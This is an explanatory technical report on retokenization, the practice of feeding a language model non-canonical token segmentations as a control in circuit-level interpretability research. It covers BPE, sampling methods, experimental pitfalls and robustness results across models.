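# Retokenization as a control in language-model interpretability

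## What tokenization is and what the control is meant to test

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Before the text reaches the network, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens (whole words, pieces of words, single characters or punctuation marks) and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The network receives only these numbers. There are usually many ways to cut a string into tokens from the same vocabulary, but the tokenizer always cuts a given string the same way, and models normally train only on that version.

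Retokenization means splitting a string into different tokens from those the tokenizer would normally produce, then feeding them to the trained model. The text and the model's weights stay the same. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's output by how its internal components work, can use this as a control. Suppose a team studying normally tokenized text finds a group of components that seems to track people's names. If the group really tracks names, it should still do so when "John" is split into "J" and "ohn".

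### How byte-pair encoding cuts a string

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) applied it to machine translation so that a system with a fixed vocabulary could represent an unknown word as a sequence of smaller, known units. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-2 through GPT-4o, the Llama and Gemma families, Pythia, OLMo and early versions of Claude among the models that use BPE.

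A BPE tokenizer gets its vocabulary before the language model trains. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure, which starts with single characters (some versions start with bytes, the units in which computers store them). It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, adds that token to the vocabulary and records the join as a merge rule. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches the size the designers want. The result is an ordered list of merge rules.

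To encode a new string, the tokenizer splits it into characters, then repeatedly joins the neighbouring pair whose rule is highest on the list until no rule applies. The process is deterministic, so a string always yields the same tokens. Merges also do not cross the spaces between words, so a given word gets the same tokens in every sentence, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Broken Tokens?*.

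The order of the rules can produce odd splits. GPT-2 cuts "Thing" into [T, hing], although its vocabulary also contains "Th" and "ing". GPT-2's learned tokens are numbered in the order they were learned, and "hing" is 722 while "Th" is 817, so the rule that builds "hing" applies first and uses up the "h". BPE also doesn't follow the word parts that a linguist would pick out. Gemma's tokenizer cuts "tongueless" into [tong, uel, ess], but Geh and colleagues found that the Gemma model gives slightly more probability to [tongue, less] (0.518) than to the tokenizer's split (0.474).

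### One canonical tokenization, many others

Llama 2's tokenizer splits the word "Tokens" into [Tok, ens]. But its vocabulary also contains "en", "s", "To" and "ken", so [Tok, en, s] and [To, ken, s] spell the same word. (These examples omit the mark that Llama 2 puts at the front for the preceding space.) The sequence that the tokenizer returns is the canonical tokenization. Any other sequence of tokens from the same vocabulary that decodes to the same string is a non-canonical tokenization.

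[Tok, en, s] is a refinement because it keeps the canonical boundary after "Tok" and only splits further. [To, ken, s] is a boundary-crossing segmentation because the token "ken" spans that boundary. Character-level tokenization gives every character its own token. The length ratio is the number of tokens in the retokenized input divided by the number in its canonical form.

| Segmentation of "Tokens" | Kind | Length ratio |
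| --- | --- | --- |
| [Tok, ens] | canonical | 1 |
| [Tok, en, s] | refinement | 1.5 |
| [To, ken, s] | boundary-crossing | 1.5 |
| [T, o, k, e, n, s] | character-level (also a refinement) | 3 |

A refinement always adds tokens to the input, but a segmentation that crosses the canonical token boundaries does not always do so. For example, [Th, ing] has as many tokens as the canonical [T, hing], and [tongue, less] has one fewer than the canonical [tong, uel, ess].

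Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, put this formally. Write Σ* for the set of all finite strings and V* for the set of all finite sequences of tokens from the vocabulary V. The tokenizer is a function T_canon from Σ* to V*. A second function, decode, goes from V* back to Σ* by joining up the text of the tokens. Decoding the tokenizer's output returns the original string, decode(T_canon(x)) = x, and the set of all valid tokenizations of x is

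T(x) = { t ∈ V* : decode(t) = x }.

The canonical tokenization is one member of T(x). If you decode a non-canonical sequence and encode the string again, you get the canonical sequence rather than the one you started with. Vieira and colleagues use this to test whether a sequence t is canonical, which is true exactly when T_canon(decode(t)) = t.

T(x) grows very quickly with the length of x. A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps between characters, and each gap may or may not contain a cut, so there are at most 2^(n−1) segmentations. "Tokens" has seven characters including its space mark, so it has at most 64 segmentations. Geh and colleagues count 52 that use only tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary. For the abstract of their paper, the number exceeds 10^267.

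Ordinary training includes none of these alternatives. Vieira and colleagues stress that more data would not help, because every training text passes through the same deterministic tokenizer. Llama 2 accordingly assigns about 0.996 of its probability for "Tokens" to the canonical sequence and the rest to the other 51 sequences combined. Some developers do train with randomized tokenization, such as BPE-dropout, which skips merges at random.

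### The parts of a model and the tools for studying them

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each input token, a transformer keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream at that position. In GPT-2, it starts as the sum of one vector for the token's identity and one for its place in the sequence. Each layer reads the stream and adds its result back in. At the end, the model turns the stream at the last position into logits, which are scores for every vocabulary entry as the next token. Because each token, rather than each word, has its own stream, a name may occupy one stream under one segmentation and three under another.

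Attention heads carry information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to the current token and the ones before it, then copies over some of the information from the positions with large weights. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work within a single position, transforming what is already in the stream there.

A circuit is a subset of these components and their connections that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a particular behaviour. In a much-studied example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The paper attributes the behaviour mostly to 26 attention heads. Some respond to the second "John", others use that signal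 to direct attention away from "John", and the name movers, at the end, copy the remaining name.

To ablate a component is to switch it off by setting its output to zero or some uninformative value. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero, so they used the component's average output over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is which and keeps the grammar. Researchers also use ablation to compute the usual score for a circuit, faithfulness, which is how much of the full model's behaviour the circuit reproduces when they ablate everything outside it. For IOI, the measure was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The whole model averaged 3.56, and the circuit alone reached 87% of that. Such figures depend on the ablation method. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation,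 and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that changing the method can reverse the ranking of techniques for finding circuits.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes activation patching as a test of a model component that uses three runs. The clean run uses the original prompt, and the researcher stores the activations. The corrupt run uses a prompt that lacks the information the task depends on. The patched run repeats one of these runs, but replaces one component's activation with the same component's activation from the other. The component is sufficient to restore the behaviour if its clean activation brings the behaviour back in the corrupt run, and necessary if its corrupt activation disrupts the behaviour in the clean run.

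A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's stored activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a name. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) gives this weakness as the reason for preferring interventions.

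Sparse autoencoders address a different problem, which is that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers call these directions features and often name them after the texts that activate them most strongly. If all those texts share a token, the name may describe a meaning when the feature is actually responding to the token.

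### The trouble with single-token words

Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates and filled them with random names, places and objects, each a single token. Single tokens are practical because researchers need the same position to play the same role in each sentence when they average a head's activity over many sentences, and want the answer to be one token when they score it by its logit. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, observe that the IOI analysis relies on five single-token roles common to all the templates. For their own experiment on gender bias, they chose 32 single-token professions.

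Hanna and colleagues instead needed years that span more than one token. They studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and they excluded every year that GPT-2 encodes as one token. Each remaining year splits into a century and a two-digit ending. The tokenizer still determined which years the prompts included.

The restriction affects even research on split words. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), a study of how models put word fragments back together, compares each artificially split word with its single-token form. Rare words, technical terms and many proper names have no single-token form, so the method cannot be used on them.

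The evidence for a circuit therefore tends to come from a sample that the tokenizer has filtered. In the IOI sentences, every name is also one token at one position, so a circuit that copies names would give the same answers as one that copies whichever token stood in a certain place. Wang and colleagues found that the heads that respond to a repeated name also attend to earlier copies of the current token in random sequences, which contain no names. The heads that turn attention away from "John" pass on one signal for the token to avoid and another for the position to avoid, and the position signal has the larger effect. These findings don't show that the circuit is wrong, but they leave open whether "finds the repeated name" describes the computation or only its result on these sentences.

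Sometimes a result clearly depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Haklay and colleagues report 100% accuracy on the year task for GPT-2 small and 0% for Llama-3-8B, a far larger model. Llama-3's tokenizer splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, but the prompt ends with the two-digit token "17". Another two-digit token presumably never followed "17" in the training data, so the model outputs blank space. The 0% score therefore doesn't show that Llama-3-8B is unable to determine which of two years is later.

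### What moving the cuts can separate

In this report, a computation is tokenizer-bound if its result depends partly on where the tokenizer splits the text, and conceptual if its result depends on the text's content and stays the same when the splits move. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) gives a plausible example of each in how Llama-2-7b copies text from earlier in its input.

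Token induction heads copy one token at a time by attending to the token that comes next in the earlier passage and raising its probability. Concept induction heads attend to the end of a multi-token word and carry over the whole word. Ablating the strongest token induction heads left the model unable to copy nonsense sequences, though it could still translate words and supply synonyms. When given a passage to repeat, it paraphrased, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Ablating the concept induction heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but left verbatim copying intact.

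The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, because either route is enough for the task. A correct copy therefore isn't evidence of which route produced it. When the researchers repeated the experiment with only single-token words, the two routes separated less clearly. Token heads may be able to help with tasks about meaning when each word is one token. This is a problem for circuit research, which typically uses single-token words.

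Retokenization separates token from word by moving the token boundaries within the same string. The researcher runs the model on the canonical tokenization and on one or more other members of T(x), checks that it can still do the task, and compares what the circuit's components do in each run. The ideal for this comparison is what Ghosh and Jyothi call tokenization invariance: f(t₁) ≈ f(t₂) for any two tokenizations t₁ and t₂ of the same string. Their f may be the model's answers, its logits or its internal representations, and here the researcher tests for invariance in the circuit's components. A conceptual mechanism should be close to invariant, but a tokenizer-bound one should not, at least when the boundaries move where it is sensitive to them.

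The result needs more careful interpretation than this, because a conceptual circuit can fail merely because earlier layers did not reassemble the word. Circuits with different connections may also share the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a single copying task, using common tokens for some and rare ones for others. As far as they could tell, the circuits performed the same computation despite their different connections.

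### What stays fixed and what does not

Other ways of varying a prompt change its text. A paraphrase may shift the meaning slightly, a typo damages a word, and a new layout adds or removes characters. If a circuit then behaves differently, the changed text may be the cause. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, argue for retokenization on the grounds that it leaves every byte of the prompt unchanged, adds no new vocabulary and sets no new task.

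Retokenization still changes the network's input in more than one way. Most retokenized prompts are longer, so everything after the first new split moves to a later position. A head that always attends to the previous token, as some heads in the IOI circuit do, may now attend to a fragment of a name instead of the whole name. Extra tokens also add computation, because a transformer runs all its layers at every position. Jain and colleagues describe retokenization as changing the granularity and order of the model's processing. Segmentations with a length ratio of 1, such as [Th, ing] for [T, hing], avoid the added length, but they exist for only some strings.

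The input's familiarity to the model is harder to hold constant. Zheng and colleagues found that models treat retokenized input as though it contained spelling mistakes. A base model, which has had no further training on following requests, imitated these apparent mistakes and answered a question about a recipe with "I aam glade tio hear". Instruction-tuned models, which have had that training, often cope with retokenized input. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its normal performance on randomly retokenized English benchmarks.

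Jain and colleagues compared retokenization with typos in OLMo-2-7B, measuring how far each shifted the residual stream at the last token of programming prompts. For both, the average shift stabilized during training in every layer except the last, where it grew. So although a retokenized prompt has the same text as the original, the network may process it like a prompt with typos. If a circuit's behaviour changes under retokenization, the cause could be the new token boundaries or the input's resemblance to misspelled text.

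## Producing alternative segmentations of a prompt

The control requires at least one non-canonical tokenization of the prompt, and usually several. Some procedures split a single word, while others resegment the whole text. They also differ in how many token boundaries they move, how much they lengthen the input, and which members of T(x) they can produce.

### Splitting one word, or splitting everything

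The smallest change replaces one canonical token with shorter ones. In the IOI prompt about Mary and John, a researcher might replace only the second "John" with [J, ohn]. GPT-2 and similar models process text from left to right, so every activation before that word stays exactly the same. This makes a single split the easiest retokenization to trace through a circuit.

When a word occurs twice in a prompt, the researcher has to decide whether to split one copy or both, and whether to split them the same way. Some heads in the IOI circuit attend to earlier copies of the current token. If only the second "John" is split, "J" and "ohn" have no earlier copies for those heads to attend to. Splitting both names the same way restores the match. Splitting them differently, say into [J, ohn] and [Jo, hn] if the vocabulary has those pieces, is a harder test because the two names match as text but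 share no token.

Character-level tokenization, the other extreme, involves no random choice, so any two teams using the same tokenizer will test the same input. It suits stress tests and spelling tasks, such as the letter-counting and acronym tasks for which Zheng and colleagues used it. But it offers only one segmentation per string, usually far longer than the canonical one.

### Drawing a segmentation at random

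Between these extremes there are usually too many segmentations to run them all, so researchers sample. To give each segmentation the same chance, the sampler first has to count them. For the string "cats" and the vocabulary {c, a, t, s, ca, at, ts, cat, cats}, let N(i) be the number of ways to segment the first i characters, with N(0) = 1 for the empty string. The last token in each segmentation covers characters j + 1 to i for some j, and any segmentation of the first j characters can come before it. So N(i) is the sum of N(j) over every j for which characters j + 1 to i form a token in the vocabulary.

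| Text so far | Possible last tokens, with the count each contributes | N(i) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (empty) | none | 1 |
| c | c: 1 | 1 |
| ca | a: 1, ca: 1 | 2 |
| cat | t: 2, at: 1, cat: 1 | 4 |
| cats | s: 4, ts: 2, cats: 1 | 7 |

The sampler then works backwards from the end of the string. It draws the last token as "s", "ts" or "cats" with probability 4/7, 2/7 or 1/7. If it draws "s", the remaining string is "cat", whose last token is "t", "at" or "cat" with probability 2/4, 1/4 or 1/4. If it then draws "t", the remaining string is "ca", whose last token is "a" or "ca" with probability 1/2 each. Drawing "ca" gives the segmentation [ca, t, s], which has probability 4/7 × 2/4 × 1/2 = 1/7. The counts cancel in the same way for every segmentation, so all seven have probability 1/7. A sampler that gave the possible last tokens equal chances at each step would return [cats] with probability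 1/3 and [ca, t, s] with probability only 1/18.

Ghosh and Jyothi sample whole prompts this way using a multi-valued decision diagram, a structure that Geh and colleagues had applied to tokenization. Each node is a position in the string, and each edge is a token that runs from one position to a later one, so every path from the first node to the last is one tokenization. The diagram for "cats" has five nodes and nine edges. Counting the paths takes time proportional to the number of edges, so it stays fast even when the number of paths is very large. The sampler builds a path edge by edge, choosing each edge with a probability proportional to the number of ways to tokenize the rest of the string after it.

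Uniform sampling from T(x) can produce any segmentation, including those that cross canonical boundaries, so it suits a broad test of invariance. However, it often splits the text heavily, because fine segmentations tend to outnumber coarse ones. The seven segmentations of "cats", for example, average 2.6 tokens, although the vocabulary contains the whole word. The sampler can also return the canonical tokenization. This is very unlikely for a long prompt, but it happens often enough for a single word that the researcher should check for it and draw again.

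### Splitting only the canonical tokens

Zheng and colleagues apply the same idea inside each canonical token. Their algorithm works from left to right, picking each piece with a probability proportional to the number of ways to complete the token after it. For "cats", there are 3 completions after "c", 2 after "ca", 1 after "cat" and 1 after "cats", which again makes 7. Because the algorithm splits each token separately, it keeps all the canonical boundaries, and each refinement of the prompt is equally likely. Leaving the token whole is one of the outcomes, so "cats" would stay in one piece in a seventh of the draws.

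Jain and colleagues add a parameter, p_retok, that controls how much of the text changes. Each canonical token is considered separately and passed to this splitter with probability p_retok. At 0 the prompt stays canonical, and at 1 every token goes through the splitter. Intermediate values can show whether a circuit fails gradually or as soon as a few words are retokenized.

StochasTok produces alternative segmentations by repeatedly picking a token at random and replacing it with a pair of shorter ones. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* that this method favours some segmentations over others and cannot reach all of them. Their example vocabulary contains the single letters and the tokens "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution", so [re, v, ol, ution] is a valid segmentation of "revolution". StochasTok cannot reach it because no two tokens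 in the vocabulary join to make "revolution". Steger and colleagues instead propose Uniform-K, which samples uniformly among segmentations with a chosen total number of splits. If the canonical prompt has m tokens, K splits give m + K tokens, so the researcher fixes the length ratio in advance at (m + K)/m.

### BPE-dropout

BPE-dropout changes how the tokenizer segments text instead of editing the finished segmentation. In *BPE-Dropout* (2019), the tokenizer still starts from characters, but at each step it ignores each available merge with probability p and applies the highest-ranked merge that is left. With p = 0 this is ordinary BPE, and with p = 1 the word stays split into characters. Developers who use it in training usually set p to 0.1.

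Dropping one merge can allow a different one, so BPE-dropout can also move canonical boundaries. If GPT-2's tokenizer drops the "hing" merge when it encodes "Thing", it can join "T" and "h" instead and return [Th, ing].

At low values of p, the method produces very little variety. Cognetta, Zouhar and Okazaki (2024), in *Distributional Properties of Subword Regularization*, sampled the word "tokenization" at p = 0.1 and got [to, ken, ization] in 97.77% of draws and [to, ke, n, ization] in another 1.89%. This is partly because a merge that the tokenizer ignores at one step usually becomes available again at the next. A researcher who draws 100 segmentations of such a word at p = 0.1 will therefore mostly test the same segmentation.

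Cognetta and colleagues suggest that, with a chosen probability, each word's segmentation be drawn uniformly from all its possible segmentations, and that the word otherwise keep its canonical form. This leaves most of the text's segmentation unchanged but varies the altered words widely. BPE-dropout is still a convenient way to cover a range of sequence lengths. Zheng and colleagues ran it with dropout probability p from 0.1 to 0.9, then grouped the results by the length ratio they obtained, because p does not determine the ratio.

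### Refinements and boundary-crossing segmentations

Refinements are useful for comparing circuits because every canonical token still ends at a token boundary. If the tokenizer returns [Tok, ens] and the researcher uses [Tok, en, s], the model has processed exactly "Tokens" at the second position of the first run and at the third position of the second. The residual streams at those two positions can reasonably be compared because they follow the same text, although comparing a whole circuit takes more care. With [To, ken, s], which is not a refinement, the model goes from "To" straight to "Token", so there is no position at which it has processed exactly "Tok".

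Suppose the small vocabulary above lacked "cats" and the tokenizer returned [cat, s]. The word would then have three refinements, [ca, t, s], [c, at, s] and [c, a, t, s], and two boundary-crossing segmentations, [ca, ts] and [c, a, ts]. Only the last two remove the boundary after "cat". Refinements always keep it, so a circuit that depends on that boundary could pass every test with refinements.

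Boundary-crossing segmentations that keep the original number of tokens are especially useful for numbers. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so it encodes 1000000 as [100, 000, 0]. Zheng and colleagues regrouped the digits from the right, giving [1, 000, 000]. Both have three tokens, but the second grouping lines up with thousands and millions. For testing a proposed arithmetic circuit, this change is more informative than splitting the number into single digits, which also adds four tokens.

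Some boundary-crossing segmentations, such as [tongue, less], are more probable under the model than the canonical one. In a more extreme case, Gemma's tokenizer encodes "Hypnopaturist" as [Hyp, nop, atu, rist], but Geh and colleagues found that the model assigns this segmentation only 0.0004 of the string's total probability and assigns 0.9948 to [Hyp, no, patu, rist]. Such cases are rare, but where they occur, they weaken the objection that a retokenized word is simply less familiar. Starting with refinements is sensible because their positions are easy to match. Boundary-crossing segmentations can then be added to test the boundaries that refinements leave in place.

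### How much to change, and how often

Ghosh and Jyothi retokenized the whole user prompt, including the instructions and the answer choices, but not the system prompt or the special tokens. Jain and colleagues retokenized only the task content, such as the question and its options on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Retokenizing only the content makes the result easier to interpret, because a model that processes the instructions incorrectly may fail even if the circuit under study works normally.

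Retokenizing a prompt can corrupt its special tokens. A chat model receives the marker that opens the user's turn as one reserved vocabulary entry. A sampler could split the marker's written form into ordinary tokens that spell the same string, but the model would then receive punctuation and letters instead of the signal it learned in training. The sampler could also make the opposite error and insert the reserved entry where the user's text happens to contain the written form. Researchers can prevent both errors by removing special tokens from the sampler's vocabulary and retokenizing only the text between them.

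Length is harder to control. Accuracy generally falls as the length ratio rises, so a difference in accuracy between two segmentations with different ratios may be partly due to length. The counting method can control for length if it keeps a separate count for each number of tokens. "Cats" has one segmentation with one token, two with two tokens, three with three and one with four. A researcher who wants exactly two tokens would choose between [cat, s] and [ca, ts] with equal probability.

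Ghosh and Jyothi ran one benchmark using only segmentations with length ratios from 0.95 to 1.05. For 12 of the 24 languages, including English, they report no score for ratios below 1, presumably because too few such segmentations exist. A ratio close to 1 can also mean that most of the prompt still has its canonical segmentation, so it helps to report the share of words whose segmentation changed along with the ratio.

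Another way to control for length is to split a word that the circuit should not depend on. In the IOI prompt, splitting either "store" or the second "John" into two tokens moves the final "to" by one position. If only the split in "John" disturbs the circuit, the extra token alone is not the cause.

A single segmentation can be unrepresentative, perhaps because it contains a fragment that is rare in the training data or is itself a word with another meaning. Ghosh and Jyothi averaged over five random seeds. Jain and colleagues drew 30 segmentations of each prompt at each of five values of p_retok, which gives 151 versions including the canonical one. A single target word may have few enough segmentations to run them all instead of sampling. "Tokens", for example, has 52.

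### Faults that can spoil the test

The basic check is to decode the new sequence and compare it with the original string byte for byte. Some decoding software cleans up spaces by default, so the researcher should turn that off. The researcher should also run Vieira and colleagues' test for canonical sequences, in case the sampler returned the original tokenization.

Spaces cause many failed round trips. In most vocabularies the token for a word in running text includes the space before it, so " cat" and "cat" are different tokens. Replacing " cat" with [c, at] deletes a space from the prompt. Running the tokenizer on each fragment separately can add spaces, because some tokenizers, including Llama 2's, put a space mark at the front of whatever they encode. Looking up the fragments directly in the vocabulary is safer. The researcher should decide whether separating only the space, as in [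 , cat], counts as splitting the word, since all its letters stay together.

In many writing systems, a character takes more than one byte. Zheng and colleagues point out that a Chinese character usually takes three in UTF-8, the standard encoding, so character-level tokenization of Chinese differs from byte-level tokenization. If the vocabulary has no token for a rare character, the model receives it as a series of byte tokens. These decode to readable text only when combined, so the round-trip check has to decode the whole sequence at once instead of joining separately decoded tokens.

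Some tokenizers allow few alternative segmentations of text in certain languages. Ghosh and Jyothi found that Qwen3's tokenizer already splits Bengali, Gujarati, Tamil and several other languages almost into characters. An average Gujarati sentence has about 13 valid tokenizations under Qwen3's tokenizer, compared with roughly 10^60 under Gemma 3's. Many Armenian sentences have only the canonical tokenization under Qwen3's. If a circuit persists after retokenization in such a language, the tokenization may have barely changed, so researchers should count the members of T(x) before they interpret the result.

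The end of the prompt needs separate attention because the model predicts the answer from there. Zheng and colleagues discuss the partial token problem, in which a prompt stops partway through what would normally be a single token. The model then gives unexpectedly low probability to the text that completes it. A trailing space can cause this, since the next word's usual token would have included the space. Retokenizing the last word can cause a related problem. After the canonical token " to", the next token normally starts a new word, but after [ t, o] the model may give more probability to fragments that continue a longer word, such as "together". Unless the study is about the ending, it is best to leave the last word canonical and remove any trailing space.

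The most deceptive fault occurs when software re-encodes the text without warning. If the researcher passes a retokenized prompt through an interface that accepts only text, the tokenizer turns it back into the canonical sequence. The experiment then compares the canonical run with itself, and the circuit appears unaffected by retokenization. The researcher can rule this out by supplying token IDs directly and recording the IDs that enter the network.

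### Keeping the tokens that the model produced

The same fault can affect text that a model writes. Models train only on canonical sequences, but they sometimes produce non-canonical ones. Geh and colleagues sampled text from Gemma, Llama 2 and Mamba without a prompt and found that longer text was less likely to be canonical. Most of the non-canonical samples were code or text in languages other than English. Zheng and colleagues, however, observed that instruction-tuned models consistently answered in canonical tokens, even when the prompt was not canonical.

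Engineers have met this problem in reinforcement learning, where a training program scores a model's output and then adjusts the model on the tokens it sampled. *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post about vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, gives the example of a model that writes "HAVING" as [H, AVING]. If the system stores only the text and encodes it again later, it gets [HAV, ING], and training adjusts the model on tokens it did not generate. Parsing a tool call and writing it out again can also change the spacing, and two programs may format the same conversation differently. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the token IDs for both the prompt and the output.

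Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* states the remedy as one rule, "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". LMSYS (2026) calls this principle token-in-token-out, meaning that the trainer must evaluate exactly the sequence the model consumed and produced. Interpretability researchers who study a model's written reasoning need the same records, because their baseline is the sequence the model produced, whether or not it is canonical.

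A re-encoded transcript can misrepresent the tokens a model processed. In a forum discussion, a researcher described an example involving a toy model with two layers and a residual stream 16 numbers wide. The model learned to add three-digit numbers when each digit was a separate token, but not when a token held several digits. It pads numbers with zeros and writes them backwards, so 57 + 68 = 125 becomes "750 + 860 = 521". The model processes this as 13 tokens, including the start and end markers, and produces the answer one digit at a time. When software stores the text and encodes it again, each number becomes a single token and the sequence shrinks to seven tokens.

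The new transcript makes it look as if the model found the whole sum in one step, which it cannot do. A linear probe on the re-encoded answer would read a position that did not exist in the original run and would miss the three positions where the model worked out the digits. The researcher trained the model to behave this way, so the example does not show that ordinary models hide arithmetic like this. In the same discussion, the researcher estimated that 0% to 5% of the tokens real models produce are non-canonical, depending on context.

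## Checking that the model can still do the task

Before looking for the circuit in a retokenized run, the researcher needs to check whether the model still gives the right answer. Suppose "John" becomes [J, ohn] in the IOI prompt and the name movers stop copying "Mary". If the model has also stopped answering "Mary", this doesn't show that the circuit depends on single-token names, because an earlier layer may have failed to recognize the split name and left the name movers without a usable signal.

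If the model fails the task, the faithfulness score also becomes unreliable, because it divides the circuit's logit difference by the whole model's. If retokenization reduced the whole model's average logit difference on IOI from 3.56 to 0.1, a circuit with a difference of 0.2 would score 200% and a circuit with −0.1 would score −100%, although both differences are close to zero.

### Scoring the retokenized task

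Retention is a model's performance on retokenized input as a percentage of its performance on canonical input. If a model answers 80% of canonical prompts correctly and 72% of the retokenized ones, its retention is 90%.

This figure overstates retention on multiple-choice tasks, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. Let C be the canonical score, R the retokenized score and g the score from guessing. Retention above chance is (R − g)/(C − g). On a four-option test, where g is 25%, if the score falls from 85% to 40%, ordinary retention (R/C) is 47% but retention above chance is only 25%.

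Accuracy can also hide a change in how well the model does a circuit task. If an IOI answer counts as correct whenever "Mary" has a higher logit than "John", accuracy could stay at 100% while the average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 0.5. The researcher should therefore score retokenized prompts with the same measure that the original circuit study used.

### Instruction-tuned models on English tasks

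The broadest evidence for English comes from Zheng and colleagues, who ran three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. Eleven are multiple-choice tests on subjects such as school science and common sense, and nine require a written answer, such as the solution to a maths problem. Each model received the questions in canonical form, as random refinements and at character level, with no extra training. The table gives average retention over the 20 benchmarks.

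| Model | Random refinement | Character-level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Averages like these can hide large differences between tasks. With character-level tokenization, Qwen's score did not fall on DROP, a test of reading comprehension. But on Winograd, which tests whether a model can identify which of two things a pronoun refers to, its score fell from 72.4% to 45.8%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Despite the 90.8% average, a researcher could not use character-level tokenization to study how Qwen resolves pronouns, because Qwen no longer does so better than chance.

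Finer segmentation generally hurts the model's performance more. When Zheng and colleagues varied the length ratio with BPE-dropout, average retention fell as the ratio rose (rank correlation test, p = 0.003). A circuit that seems to disappear at character level may therefore be worth testing again at a lower ratio, where the model can still do the task.

### Smaller, older and newer models

Two models with similar scores on canonical input can score very differently when words are split. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested several instruction-tuned models on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions. The table below gives scores from their paper and those that Zheng and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B on the same benchmark.

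| Model | Canonical accuracy | Character-level accuracy | Retention | Retention above chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.3% | 85.6% | 93% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.3% | 69.8% | 76% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 89.6% | 65.1% | 73% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0% | 53.3% | 61% | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | 60% | 44% |
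| OLMo-2-7B | 85.4% | 36.4% | 43% | 19% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 83.5% | 25.1% | 30% | 0% |

Accuracy varies across these models by only 13 points with canonical tokenization but by 68 with character-level tokenization, where Mistral-7B-v0.1, from 2023, drops to chance. Within each family, the larger model loses less accuracy, and Yang and colleagues connect this to how early the model rebuilds whole words from their characters. Size does not explain the differences between families, since Qwen2.5-1.5B does far better than OLMo-2-7B.

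Ghosh and Jyothi found a similar but weaker trend in Qwen3. Between the 4B and 14B versions, the average performance loss from random retokenization fell from 21.1% to 16.2% on maths problems and from 14.6% to 10.8% on reading questions. The canonical score also needs checking. On a four-option knowledge test, the 4B model often ignored the instruction to reply with a letter, and its canonical score was only 25.9%, about what guessing would give. Retokenization appeared to improve this score by 27%, but the improvement is meaningless because the baseline was at chance.

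Very small models can lose their ability to do a task when the text is retokenized. Steger and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model on canonical text and tested it with an average of one extra split for every two canonical tokens. Its accuracy fell from 37.8% to 27.2% on ARC-Easy, which is close to chance, and from 66% to 49% on COPA, a two-option test of cause and effect. GPT-2 small, the model in the IOI study, has about 124 million parameters. That is much closer to the size of this model than to the 7B and 8B models that do well, so GPT-2 small can't be assumed to handle retokenized prompts.

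The newest models in these studies are Qwen3 and Gemma 3, both from 2025. The largest is Gemma 3 27B, from Jain and colleagues' comparison of model families. The studies do not cover the frontier models of 2026. The trend within families suggests that those models would lose less performance, but Jain and colleagues found a larger gap between canonical and retokenized performance in Gemma than in Qwen3-8B, so size does not reliably predict the loss. Outsiders would also have difficulty testing the strongest closed models, because retokenization requires an interface that accepts token IDs.

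### Why base models write garbled answers

Much circuit research uses base models, such as GPT-2 small, and base models respond to retokenized text differently from instruction-tuned ones. Zheng and colleagues compared versions of the same models from successive stages of training. Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by training it first on example requests with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then on preferences between answers.

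Zheng and colleagues gave each version open-ended requests tokenized at character level and measured the share of words in its replies that were among the 10,000 most common English words. The base versions of OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 scored at most 0.317 on this measure, and at most 0.260 on a grammar score that also runs from 0 to 1. Most of the improvement in later versions came from supervised fine-tuning.

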